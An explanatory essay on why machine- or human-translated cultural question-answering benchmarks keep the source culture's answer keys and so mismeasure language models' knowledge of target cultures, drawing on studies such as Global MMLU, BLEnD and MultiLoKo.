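# Why translating cultural question-answering benchmarks does not test understanding across cultures

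## What does a cultural question-answering benchmark measure?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) and report the share of its replies that match the known answers. The questions in a cultural question-answering benchmark are about the life of a particular group of people, such as what they eat for breakfast, when their children start school and how they mourn. Most widely used benchmarks began in English, and researchers usually translate them to test models in other languages. Much of what they report about models in Estonian, Korean or Swahili therefore rests on questions first written in English.

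Each question in a benchmark is called an item, and its answer key is the answer or answers that the benchmark's makers count as correct. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 16,000 English exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Its makers did not set out to test culture, but it still contains plenty of cultural material. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global MMLU* that it includes whole sets of questions on US history, law and accounting.

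Benchmark items are mainly multiple-choice or short-answer. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of options, usually four. These items are easy to mark, but with four options a model that guesses at random will still get about a quarter of them right. In a short-answer item, the model writes its own reply, and the marker has to decide whether, for example, "rice porridge" counts when the key has "porridge". *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday life in 16 countries and regions, uses software to reduce words to their base forms, then accepts a reply if it matches any answer that local people gave to the same question. *BLEnD* reports that this method still rejects some right answers, because no list includes every way of phrasing them. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where every question has exactly one right answer, uses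 a second language model to mark replies and instructs it to accept aliases and variant spellings.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Readers mostly want to know which model does better, and that can depend on small choices in the scoring. Chen and colleagues ran 21 models on their 1,064 questions. GPT-5.5 got 55.1% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.5%. But Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 38.8% of the questions, against 1.7% for GPT-5.5. On the questions each model did attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 64.5% right and GPT-5.5 got 56.1%. Chen and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones (an average that stays close to the lower of the two), which gives GPT-5.5 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 49.0. Someone who minds a wrong answer much more than a missing one could reasonably rank Claude Opus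 4.7 higher.

### What counts as culture

*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a paper on natural language processing, describes culture as "the way of life of a collective group of people" that sets it apart from other groups. Part of culture is what the paper calls common ground, the knowledge that members of a group can assume they share. Question-answering benchmarks mostly test common ground, presumably because it is the part of a culture for which someone can write an answer key.

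The topics vary with the benchmark. Myung and colleagues cover food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. Chen and colleagues go beyond daily life to ask about history and collective memory, beliefs, social customs, turns of phrase, and cultural products and symbols, and their hardest questions concern little-known institutions and folklore. In these tests, "culture" therefore means a group's everyday habits, norms, institutions, history and shared references, so far as a short question about them can have a right answer.

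*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 375 papers and sorts the work into nine "cultural capabilities", of which cultural knowledge is only one. Others include predicting how a population will answer a survey about its values, and recognising text that would harm or offend people in a given culture. A model could get every question about funerals right and still write a tactless letter to a widow. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while covering only a small part of culture, such as trivia.

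A benchmark also has to specify whose culture it covers. Researchers need to label each item with a group, and the most readily available labels are countries and languages. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined "culture". A geographical region stood in for culture in 37 of the papers, a language in 35, and both in 17. Adilazuarda and colleagues accept this as practically useful, and a large test probably needs some such label, but these labels hide some aspects of culture.

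Myung and colleagues asked the same everyday questions in Korean about South Korea and about North Korea, and GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored 31.63 percentage points lower on North Korea. People who reviewed its mistakes found that it often answered questions about North Korea from a South Korean point of view, sometimes in words that only South Koreans use. A benchmark "in Korean" with only South Korean answers would have missed this gap and these mistakes. Myung and colleagues had very few North Korean contributors, so the North Korean answers in their key are less reliable than the rest. GPT-4 is also an old model. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition that reuses and extends their questions, one of the strongest entries scored about 99 on South Korea and about 92 on North Korea, its worst result among the 16 countries and regions. The drop in the gap from 32 points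 to 7 is only a rough guide to progress, because the systems differ and the question format may too.

### Three abilities behind one answer

In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) asked six language models, "What do people usually have for breakfast?" The options were eggs, porridge, soy milk and toast, which stood for the US, West Java (a province of Indonesia), China and the UK. They deliberately left out the place, so that every option was right somewhere and there was no answer key, to see which culture a model falls back on. Across all 304 such questions, the UK and US options together made up about 35% of the choices, though they represented only two of the 12 cultures included.

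The question has a right answer once it names a place. For West Java, the answer is porridge. A model can then succeed or fail for quite different reasons.

A cultural question-answering benchmark partly measures whether a model understands the language of the question. Somebody in West Java might ask in Sundanese, the main local language, and a model that cannot understand Sundanese will fail however much it knows about Indonesian food. Such failures can be obvious. For example, Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered some questions about Azerbaijan in Turkish.

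A benchmark can also measure cross-lingual transfer, which means using in one language what a model learned in another. Suppose a model has learned from English text that Americans eat eggs for breakfast. A user asks it in Sundanese what Americans eat for breakfast, and it answers "eggs" in good Sundanese. This ability is valuable for many purposes, but the answer doesn't show whether the model knows what people eat in West Java.

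Cross-cultural generalisation is the ability to answer correctly for cultures other than the one a model knows best, including when the same question has a different answer in each. A model that answers the same question with "eggs" for the US, "porridge" for West Java and "soy milk" for China shows some of this ability, while a model with perfect Sundanese that answers "eggs" for all three shows none.

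Setting the language of the question against the place it concerns makes the difference easier to see.

| Place in the question | Right answer when asked in English | Right answer when asked in Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| US | eggs | eggs (in Sundanese) |
| West Java | porridge | porridge (in Sundanese) |

Across each row, only the wording changes, but the correct answer changes from one row to the next. A test that uses only the top row can show that a model reads Sundanese and can transfer knowledge into it, but not whether the model knows the answers in the bottom row.

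Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, built a test on this grid, with everyday short-answer questions in seven languages, and ran eight models on it. Their results suggest that a model's ability in a language can differ from its knowledge of a culture. The small model Llama-3-8B got 74.5% right when asked in Spanish about life in the US, but 58.9% when asked in Spanish about life in Spain. The language was the same, so the gap must come largely from differences in its knowledge of the two countries. The stronger models showed a much smaller gap (GPT-4o scored 77.6% on the US and 76.5% on Spain), and all eight models are now old.

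Myung and colleagues found that for cultures whose languages have little text online, such as Sundanese and Amharic, models did better when the questions were in English than in the local language. The models evidently had some knowledge of these cultures that they could not use when asked in the local language.

Language and culture are still linked. Ying and colleagues also found that models answered questions about China better in Chinese than in English, by 8.8 points on average, and questions about Indonesia better in Indonesian, by 15.7 points. For Persian there was no such advantage (models did about one point better in English), which they attributed partly to one model with little or no Persian in its training data. Perhaps models learn many local facts from local text and recall them more easily in the language they learned them in. If so, translating a question may help or hinder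 a model for reasons unrelated to the question's difficulty.

Telling a model where the user is also isn't enough. When Arora and colleagues added a line with the user's location to their questions, the models picked the option for that place between 43% and 57% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but far from reliable. When the models were also told to choose something locally appropriate, the range rose to between 50% and 66%.

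A benchmark's design therefore determines which abilities it tests. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), a paper on one team's entry to the competition, describes the two tracks. In the short-answer track, the questions are in the local language, so a system needs both the language and the local knowledge. In the multiple-choice track, the questions are in English and the four options come from different countries or regions, so a system that knows the relevant facts about West Java can do well on questions about it without knowing Sundanese.

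### Making a version in another language

Developers have three ways to create a version of an existing benchmark in another language. The source culture is the one in which the questions and answers originated, and the target culture is that of the people the new version is meant to serve.

- Direct translation puts the question, the options and the answer key into the new language and leaves their content alone.
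- Adaptation changes the content of an item, including its answer where necessary, so that it fits the target culture.
- Native writing starts afresh, with questions that people from the target culture write in their own language or collect from local sources.

Direct translation, mostly by machine, became the default for understandable reasons. One English test and one translation system yield a test in every language the system handles. EU20, the subject of *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026), consists of five English benchmarks translated into 20 European languages with the translation service DeepL. For many languages, the realistic alternative was no broad test. Machine translation is also quick and cheap, whereas Hershcovich and colleagues call careful human translation, or original data from the target culture, "clearly the expensive option".

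The third attraction, comparable items, is more scientific. If a model answers the same question correctly in German and wrongly in Lithuanian, the difficulty of the subject cannot explain the difference, so the researcher can look to the language or the quality of the translation. Native tests do not allow this comparison. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) uses several, including a Danish test of 668 questions from the exams for citizenship and residence permits, and a Swedish test of 545 questions from the university entrance exam and licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. If a model scored 20 points higher on the Danish test than on the Swedish one, this would not show whether its Danish was better than its Swedish.

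Thellmann and colleagues ask whether a score on MMLU in Estonian or Swedish reflects command of the language, general knowledge, or familiarity with local matters. The doubt is greater for a cultural benchmark, because direct translation keeps the original answer key. A question about breakfast, translated into flawless Sundanese, may still have eggs as its right answer. A model that does well on such a test may have shown only that it can read the language and repeat what it learned about somewhere else. If translation cannot test for cross-cultural generalisation, what kind of test can, at a price researchers can afford?

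## What does translation keep from the source culture, and why do the answers matter most?

A good translation changes a question's words but keeps its meaning. In a cultural benchmark, that meaning includes the choice of topic, the assumptions, the wrong options and the answer key, all of which came from people in the source culture. Odd topics and strange assumptions are fairly easy to notice, but a wrong answer key looks just like a right one. It also does the most damage, because every score depends on it.

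### Topics, assumptions and wrong options

CommonsenseQA is an English multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and many of its questions involve snow or winter sports. Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, point out that these topics are irrelevant in Indonesia, a tropical country with only two seasons. The names and places in the questions are also mostly American. Indonesians can know what snow is, but winter topics leave less room in the test for things that Indonesians know and Americans don't.

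Topics missing from a translated benchmark are harder to notice than foreign topics that appear in it. To build *TyDi QA*, a set of questions in 11 languages, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) showed people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write a question they really wanted answered. One Bengali question was about the taste of sapodilla, a tropical fruit that English text seldom mentions, so a translated English benchmark would probably never include it. Clark and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for not translating. Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) also chose not to translate when they collected the 28,000 examples in *TyDi QA-WANA*, which covers 10 language varieties of western Asia and northern Africa.

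Questions also depend on knowledge of the source culture. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that translating a dataset can force the source culture's concepts on the target culture, and they give examples from an English common-sense dataset. In one, the reader has to judge whether Finley, who has four children, is more likely to go trick-or-treating than Colt, who has none. This makes sense only to someone who knows that American children go from door to door at Halloween asking for sweets. Another item compares the heat of jalapeño and habanero peppers, and another depends on how long a widowed person should wait before dating again. In work they discuss, Lin and colleagues machine-translated two common-sense datasets into 14 languages and used software to remove items that contained "social keywords" or emotional language. A filter like this will miss many culturally specific items, because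 words such as "jalapeño" aren't social keywords.

A translated question can also keep assumptions about roads and units of measurement. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) corrected machine translations of GAIA, a test for AI agents, which search the web and use other tools to complete a task. The Korean version of one task, about returning bottles on a road trip, still had US highways and imperial units. The reviewers put in Korean routes, metric units and a Korean recycling reward, and moved the date to a time when that reward existed. Kim and colleagues add that agents often respond to a literal translation by translating it back into English and solving the American task. When they do, the Korean wording adds little to the test.

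The wrong options in a multiple-choice question also depend on local knowledge. For *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) asked volunteers in Ghana and the US to supply both right and wrong answers to everyday questions. For a question about where to keep coins, the right answer was a piggy bank for the Americans and a susu box (a kind of savings box) for the Ghanaians. The wrong options were a wishing well and an asanka, an earthenware bowl for grinding food. A Ghanaian would rule out the asanka at once, but most Americans have never heard of one and couldn't tell that it is an unsuitable place to keep coins. A wrong option that is plausible in one culture may be too easy to rule out in another, or completely unfamiliar.

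A wrong option may also become correct in translation. Suppose an American item asks what people usually have for breakfast, with "eggs" as the correct answer and "porridge" among the wrong options. If the item is translated into Sundanese for readers in West Java, "porridge" becomes the correct answer. People who build cultural tests from scratch try to avoid this. Myung and colleagues take the wrong options for one country from answers that people in other countries gave, then use GPT-4 to block any that resemble a local answer. If "fruit" is a right answer somewhere, "apple" cannot be a wrong one there. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, annotators checked that the keyed answer was the only correct option and flagged items with several correct answers for removal. Someone who only translates an English item has no list of local answers to check the options against.

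Some writers of cultural tests use the source culture's answer as a wrong option. *CulturalTeaming* (2024) describes a system that helps people write questions that language models get wrong. One of its tips is to include an option that holds in mainstream US culture but not in some other cultures. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) presents a benchmark about the Igbo, a people of southeastern Nigeria. Of its 888 wrong options, 292 are labeled "Western Default" because they interpret Igbo life through Western assumptions such as the nuclear family. In a benchmark translated from English, answers like these could count as correct.

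### The answer key

The problem with answer keys exists even without translation. Acquaye and colleagues wrote all their questions in English. Ghanaians favoured the sun for drying herbs, while Americans favoured a food dehydrator. When the question was how a father could make Christmas more magical for his family, Americans chose a decorated tree with lots of presents, whereas Ghanaians, who call the festival Bronya, chose plenty of food, drinks and games.

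The questions came from three widely used English benchmarks, and a Ghanaian who took the original tests could lose marks for sensible answers that differ from the official ones. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions whose official answers Ghanaians seemed likely to dispute. The survey therefore shows that such questions exist, but not how common they are.

Sometimes an answer key is wrong for a more trivial reason. A rook's move to d5 is written Rd5 in English chess notation but Td5 in German, because the German for rook is "Turm". If the translators leave the English key in place, an agent that replies in correct German notation is marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also describe a key that was translated when it should have been left unchanged. The question required a three-letter country code, and the machine translation turned the right answer, CUB for Cuba, into the Arabic for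 "lion cub".

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that mismatches between a question and its answer key affect scores more than unnatural wording does. They compared the results of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, before and after the human corrections. The outcome flipped (from wrong to right or the reverse) in 67.9% of tasks where reviewers had flagged such a mismatch, about half of those with cultural problems, and 40.6% of those with unnatural wording, the most common complaint. Many tasks had several problems, so these rates can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

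Reusing an English answer key saves a great deal of work. Hershcovich and colleagues compare this practice to annotation projection, in which researchers copy labels, such as those marking a sentence's grammatical structure, from a text onto its translation. Copying labels is reasonable as long as they depend only on what the text means. But the right answer to a cultural question also depends on whose culture the question is about, and even a perfect translation doesn't change that.

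### Why the key goes wrong exactly where it matters

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) defines the answer to a question relative to when or where someone asks it. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1 October 1996 for Nigeria and 1959 for the United States. We can also define answers relative to the culture in which someone asks the question.

Let a(q, c) be the set of answers that people in culture c would accept as correct for question q. The original benchmark consists of pairs (q, a(q, A)), where A is the source culture. Direct translation puts the same pairs into the language of the target culture B, but testing knowledge of B requires (q, a(q, B)). The translated answer key is right for B only if a(q, A) and a(q, B) are the same, which can happen in two ways.

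- **The answer is the same in both cultures.** Iran is the answer to "Who produces the most pistachios in the world?" whether the question is in English or Thai. An item like this tests whether a model understands Thai and knows about pistachios. It does not test anything that separates Thai culture from American culture.
- **The question names A.** The right answer to "What do people in the US usually have for breakfast?" doesn't depend on who is asking. The key stays right in every language, but the item tests only knowledge of the US.

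In every other case, the key is wrong for B, though only partly if the two sets of answers overlap. If the question presupposes something that doesn't exist in B, a(q, B) is empty and no key would be right.

A translated item with the same answer in both cultures can still test a real fact about the target culture, but a model can get it right without knowing that fact. Take the question "Which side of the road do people drive on?", written in Britain and translated into Japanese. The British key says "left", which is also correct for Japan, but a model that knew nothing about Japanese roads and assumed Japan was like Britain would get it right too. If the question were translated into German, a model that made the same assumption about Germany would still answer "left", and the British key would mark this as correct, although Germans drive on the right.

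To distinguish a model that knows the target culture from one that assumes it is the same as the source culture, a test needs questions whose correct answers differ between the two cultures. Both models give the same answers to all other questions. A translated benchmark keeps the source culture's answers, so its answer key is wrong wherever the two cultures differ, however good the translation is.

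*Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning by more than 350 researchers, divides its questions in much the same way. The researchers translated only 103 questions, which they had written to be as "culturally agnostic" as possible. For a separate part, contributors wrote questions directly in their own languages, mostly with local foods, customs and traditions in mind. One criterion for labelling a question culturally specific was that its correct solution probably varies by region, meaning that a(q, A) and a(q, B) probably differ.

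Zhang and Choi observe that annotators often reject questions whose answers depend on an unstated location, because they can't agree on which location is assumed. To get enough of these questions, Zhang and Choi had to delete place names from existing ones. Annotators who all live in the same country would presumably assume the same location without noticing, and the question would pass.

The argument does not apply when the source benchmark already asks about B. Suppose an English benchmark contains the question "What do people in West Java usually have for breakfast?", with the answer "porridge". Translated into Sundanese, it still tests knowledge of West Java, because the question names the place and the answer came from people there. CulturalBench is such a benchmark, with 1,696 questions about 45 regions. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) translated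 more than 750 of its questions, covering 29 regions, into five languages and tested the small model Qwen3-14B on them. Its accuracy on the same facts varied significantly with the language of the question. When they instead added random strings of characters to the questions, accuracy did not vary significantly between strings. Translation was useful here for studying how language affects a model's access to cultural knowledge. But somebody first had to collect the right answers for all those regions, so translation saved the work of rewriting the questions but not the work of finding out about the cultures.

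### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the argument affects scores. A benchmark from culture A has 100 items, and its makers translate all of them into the language of culture B.

- 60 items have the same answer everywhere.
- 25 items name no place and have a different answer in B.
- 10 items name A.
- 5 items presuppose something that doesn't exist in B.

Two models both have perfect command of B's language. One knows only A and answers every question as a person in A would. The other gives the correct answers for B and also knows enough about A to answer the 10 questions that name A. The "local" test drops the 5 questions that make no sense in B and uses answers from people in B for the rest.

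| Items | Translated key: model that knows only A | Translated key: model that answers for B | Local key: model that knows only A | Local key: model that answers for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| No place named, answer differs in B | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| A named | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Something absent in B | 5 | 0 | dropped | dropped |
| Total | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 95 | 95 of 95 |

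The model that has no knowledge of B gets a perfect score on the translated benchmark, 30 points above the other model, but on the local benchmark it answers 25 fewer of the 95 items correctly.

The reversal doesn't depend on the numbers I chose. The model that knows only A gets full marks on the translated benchmark, because the key consists of A's answers. With local answers, it loses a mark on every item where B differs. One such item would be enough to reverse the order, although the gap would be tiny. The other 70 items don't affect the comparison, since both models get them right under either key.

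A developer who relied on the translated score would also be misled during training. If the developer taught the first model the 25 local answers, its score would fall from 100 to 75. Because nothing in the results would explain the drop, the developer would naturally conclude that the training had damaged the model. Hershcovich and colleagues make a related point about models trained on translated data. They write that if the evaluation data is also machine-translated, there is no trivial way of exposing the cultural biases that translation has introduced.

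Real models fall somewhere between these two extremes. When Acquaye and colleagues put their questions to Llama 3 70B without naming a country, it chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23% of the time. When the question pointed to Ghana, it chose the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time. This model is now old, but it shows that a model can have some local knowledge and still give American answers when no place is mentioned, which a translated American benchmark would mark as correct.

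### A pilot with figurative language

Kabra, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding*, ran a small pilot to find out whether they could translate an English dataset instead of collecting a new one. In the dataset, Fig-QA, a model has to choose the correct meaning of each figurative expression. They used Google Translate to translate its development set into French, Hindi and Japanese, which members of the team understood. For each language, an annotator judged 100 items, assessing separately whether the translation was accurate and whether people who grew up with the language and its main culture would understand the expression.

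| | French | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | 13% | 40% | 21% |
| Culturally irrelevant | 17% | 20% | 17% |

One American wrote "it's as classic as pancakes for breakfast", meaning that something is very classic. Most people in Japan don't think of pancakes as a traditional breakfast, so Kabra and colleagues judge that "it's not classic" would be the better interpretation there. Even a flawless Japanese translation can therefore have the wrong answer marked as correct.

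The pilot dates from 2023, and translation software has improved a lot since then, so the error rates in the first row are probably out of date. I see no reason for the second row to have changed much, because those items were unsuitable before anyone translated them. With samples of only 100 items, a result of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 25%, and the differences between the three languages are not meaningful. "Culturally irrelevant" also covers more than wrong answer keys, since an expression can be baffling in Japan without having a different meaning there.

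Figurative language is also hard to translate, because a comparison works only if people know the thing it refers to. Factual questions translate much better. For *MKQA*, Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) took 10,000 questions that real users had asked in English and had professional translators put them into 25 other languages and dialects. They wanted "geographically invariant" questions, whose answers don't depend on where someone asks. Graders checked just over 1% of the data, and Longpre and colleagues estimate that local context makes fewer than 4% of the answers wrong. Their examples are small, easily overlooked facts. The television programme "Man v. Food" has eight seasons in English but five in German, and a character in "Finding Nemo" may have a different voice actor in the German version.

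So the share of affected items might be a few per cent for general factual questions and close to a fifth for figurative language. I would expect it to be higher still for a benchmark meant to cover daily life and customs, since its makers choose questions because the answers vary. If the makers of a translated cultural benchmark follow Longpre and colleagues and keep only the questions that have the same answer everywhere, they get a reliable answer key but remove most of what made the benchmark cultural.

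### Is it wrong to ask about the source culture?

It is legitimate to ask a model about one culture in another culture's language, such as asking about American life in Sundanese. People in West Java may want to know about American customs, just as Americans may want to know about theirs, and a model that can explain American customs only in English is less useful. These questions test cross-lingual transfer.

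*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this purpose. Goldman and colleagues looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, on the assumption that models' training data would mostly contain these facts in that language. For example, Germans can easily find out that Tobias Meister is the usual German voice of Brad Pitt, but there is little about this in other languages. They used a language model to write questions and answers from the articles, translated them into the other 11 languages, and had people check the results. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models they tested, answered correctly in both the original language and the other language only about 42% of the time. When it answered correctly in the original language, it also did so in the other language 65% of the time. These models are old now, but the test clearly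 measured something that matters to users.

The annotators also made sure each question contained everything a reader would need after translation. A Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" became a question about "the Israeli adaption of Survivor". Naming the source makes a(q, c) the same for every c, so the key stays right in all 12 languages. Adding the name of A to each of the 25 problematic items in the invented example would have the same effect. The items would then fairly test cross-lingual transfer from A, but they would still contain nothing about B.

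Most translated benchmarks skip this step. Chen and colleagues say that such benchmarks "inadvertently reward cross-lingual transfer", and I think "inadvertently" is the important word. If the question doesn't name A, a model has to transfer A's answer into B's language and ignore B's own answer, yet people may still read the score as a measure of how well the model serves speakers of B's language.

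A question that doesn't specify a place has no single right answer, in Sundanese or in any other language. Spanish, for instance, is the main language of about 20 countries, and a question in Spanish doesn't show which of them the user lives in. This ambiguity doesn't justify translated benchmarks, because an answer key that accepts only the American answer is wrong if others are also acceptable.

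## How much does the source culture distort the results of translated benchmarks?

In the invented example, 40 of the 100 items depended in some way on the source culture. To estimate the share in MMLU, Singh and colleagues had 200 paid and volunteer annotators review 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three annotators tagged each question according to whether a correct answer required cultural knowledge (such as customs, beliefs or art), knowledge of a region (its landmarks, laws or units of measurement) or knowledge of a dialect of English. A question kept a tag if at least half of its annotators had applied it. The researchers called questions with any tag "culturally sensitive" and the others "culturally agnostic". In the sample, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive.

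Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the culture tags, South Asian culture for 4% and African cultures for 1.1%. North America accounts for 64.5% of the region tags and Europe for 20.4%. Almost three quarters of the questions about Western culture require knowledge of the United States.

The paper's introduction states that 28% of the questions need knowledge of Western cultures, but its own analysis shows that this figure also includes questions about places such as India, Iraq and Japan. If about 85% of those questions are Western, the Western share of the sample is nearer 24%. Annotators were also told to count references to philosophical concepts as cultural and the use of miles or gallons as regional, so a stricter definition would give a lower figure.

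The sensitive questions cluster in a few subjects. They make up 442 of the 650 humanities questions but only 19 of the 350 medical ones. A model's humanities score on translated MMLU therefore depends heavily on knowledge of Western history, law and thought, but its medical score hardly does.

We can learn little from these figures about how often translation makes an answer key wrong. One sensitive question asks what contributed to the crafting of the US Constitution, and another asks how US expansion changed after 1865. A third is about sales under the Uniform Commercial Code, an American body of law. The English answers to all three stay correct in Korean or Swahili because the questions name the place or the law. In the subject called Moral Scenarios, where every question in the sample counted as sensitive, the instructions specify moral standards in the US. MMLU's sensitive questions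 thus mostly test cross-lingual transfer of facts about the source culture, and the distortion comes from how large a share of the benchmark they make up. Singh and colleagues asked their annotators whether an answer would change over time (for 2.4% of questions it would), but not whether it would change from one country to another, which we would need to know to count the wrong keys.

### Scores and rankings on the sensitive questions

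Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the questions in 42 languages. These models date from 2024 and their scores are out of date, but the comparison between the two kinds of question is still useful.

Surprisingly, the models did better on the sensitive questions. The two large open-weight models (models that anyone can download) averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the agnostic ones, and the small models averaged 54.8% and 51.3%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the mix of subjects. Science and mathematics make up 45% of the agnostic questions and about 3% of the sensitive ones, and models scored lower on those subjects than on the humanities and social sciences.

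Global-MMLU Lite is a balanced version of the benchmark, with 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions in each of 15 languages. It leaves out the 14 subjects that had only one kind of question and draws equal numbers of each kind from the rest. Models did worse on its sensitive questions than on its agnostic ones. So their advantage on sensitive questions in the full benchmark probably came from the mix of subjects and had little to do with culture.

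Singh and colleagues ranked the 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the agnostic questions, compared with 5.7 on the sensitive ones. In Japanese, no model changed rank on the agnostic questions and nine did on the sensitive ones. Most moved only one place. Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings.

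Culture may not have caused all of this difference. The agnostic questions are 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive set is also smaller, which makes its scores noisier. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points on 792 questions and 1.1 on 2,058, enough to swap two models that are close together. Drawing 792 questions at random and counting how many models change rank would test for this, but Singh and colleagues do not appear to report doing so. The sensitive set also contains hardly any science or mathematics, so a model that is strong in those subjects would drop in the ranking regardless of what it knew about culture.

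The balanced version removes most of these problems. Singh and colleagues say that rankings are still less stable on its culturally sensitive half, but in some languages they are about equally stable on both halves. In both Arabic and Chinese, for example, two of the seven models they tested changed rank on each half.

In their comparison of Nordic and Baltic tests, Thellmann and colleagues also ranked 29 models separately on the sensitive and agnostic questions in translated MMLU. The two rankings nearly matched, with a Kendall's tau between 0.91 and 0.94 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones), so only about 3% to 5% of model pairs changed order. The models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and two rankings agree easily when models differ so much in strength. Even so, the evidence that sensitive questions reorder models is weaker than it appears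 from the 5.7 and 3.4.

### Local questions beside translated ones

Dividing up MMLU can't show how a model would do on questions that come from the target culture. To test this, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages for *MultiLoKo*. They picked passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated how local each topic was, from 1 (a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (YouTube), and Hupkes and Bogoychev dropped topics rated above 3. Native speakers wrote difficult questions with a single short answer, and a different group reviewed them. Two more people then tried to answer each question, and Hupkes and Bogoychev discarded it if either person disagreed with the official answer or found the question ambiguous.

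They also had people translate the 500 English questions into the other 30 languages. For each language, they could then compare a model's score on local questions with its score on translated English ones. They reported results for 11 models on half the questions, 250 per language.

Averaged across languages, scores on the translated and local questions were almost the same, with a difference of less than one point for the three best models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o). But the differences were large in some languages, and they went in both directions. GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on the translated questions than on the local ones in one language and 14 points lower in another. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the extremes were 21 points higher and 15 points lower.

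The paper defines this difference in two opposite directions. Only the local score minus the translated score fits the paper's statement that the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the figures here use that definition.

Differences of this size are too large to be chance. With 250 questions in each set and scores of around 34%, sampling error would usually keep the gap for one language within about 8 points. But the gap doesn't measure cultural knowledge alone, because the two sets contain different questions by different writers. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on local questions, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers simply asked easier ones. Some of the 22 points may come from how easy or difficult the questions were, and the design can't separate that part from the rest. Translation is attractive because it avoids this comparability problem.

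The translated questions also produced a different ranking of languages by difficulty. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 when averaged over models, but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.45 for Qwen2.5 72B. A developer who used the translated scores to decide which languages needed more training data could easily pick the wrong ones.

The ranking of the 11 models did not change. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models but are less suitable for developing a model or choosing languages to improve. Their conclusion about comparing models rests on models whose average scores ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%. The top three also kept their order, but they were within half a point of each other, so I wouldn't read much into that.

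Hupkes and Bogoychev also translated the English questions with Google Translate, which helps separate the effect of poor wording from that of foreign content. Every model did worse on average with the machine translations than with the human ones, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. But the order of difficulty of the languages changed less between human and machine translations (a correlation of 0.88) than between local and translated questions (0.78). Better translation would therefore fix only part of the problem, and probably the smaller part.

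Machine translation can also raise scores. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on culturally sensitive questions in Yoruba when the questions were translated by machine rather than by humans. They suggest that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a test full of translationese (the traces a source language leaves in translated wording) would resemble the training data more closely than a test in ordinary Yoruba would.

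The scores are out of date. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports 65.2 for GPT-5 and 60.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the English questions and their translations. These are roughly twice the best models' scores in 2024, although the paper's method differs from the original one. We don't know whether the gap between local and translated questions has also shrunk.

We can learn little from this design about how much answer keys distort the results. Hupkes and Bogoychev required every question to have one correct short answer, and the questions are about the content of particular Wikipedia articles. An English question about an American singer's birthplace has the same answer when translated into Khmer. The difference between the two scores therefore mostly reflects the effect of asking about the wrong things.

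### Do translated scores agree with what people think of the models?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, surveyed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented benchmarks in languages other than English. Benchmark makers had written or collected 61.4% of the benchmarks in the original language. People had translated another 13.2%, and most of the rest were machine-translated. But these are shares of papers, and a few translated benchmarks get far more use than most native ones. Hupkes and Bogoychev note that language model developers mostly rely on tests translated from English.

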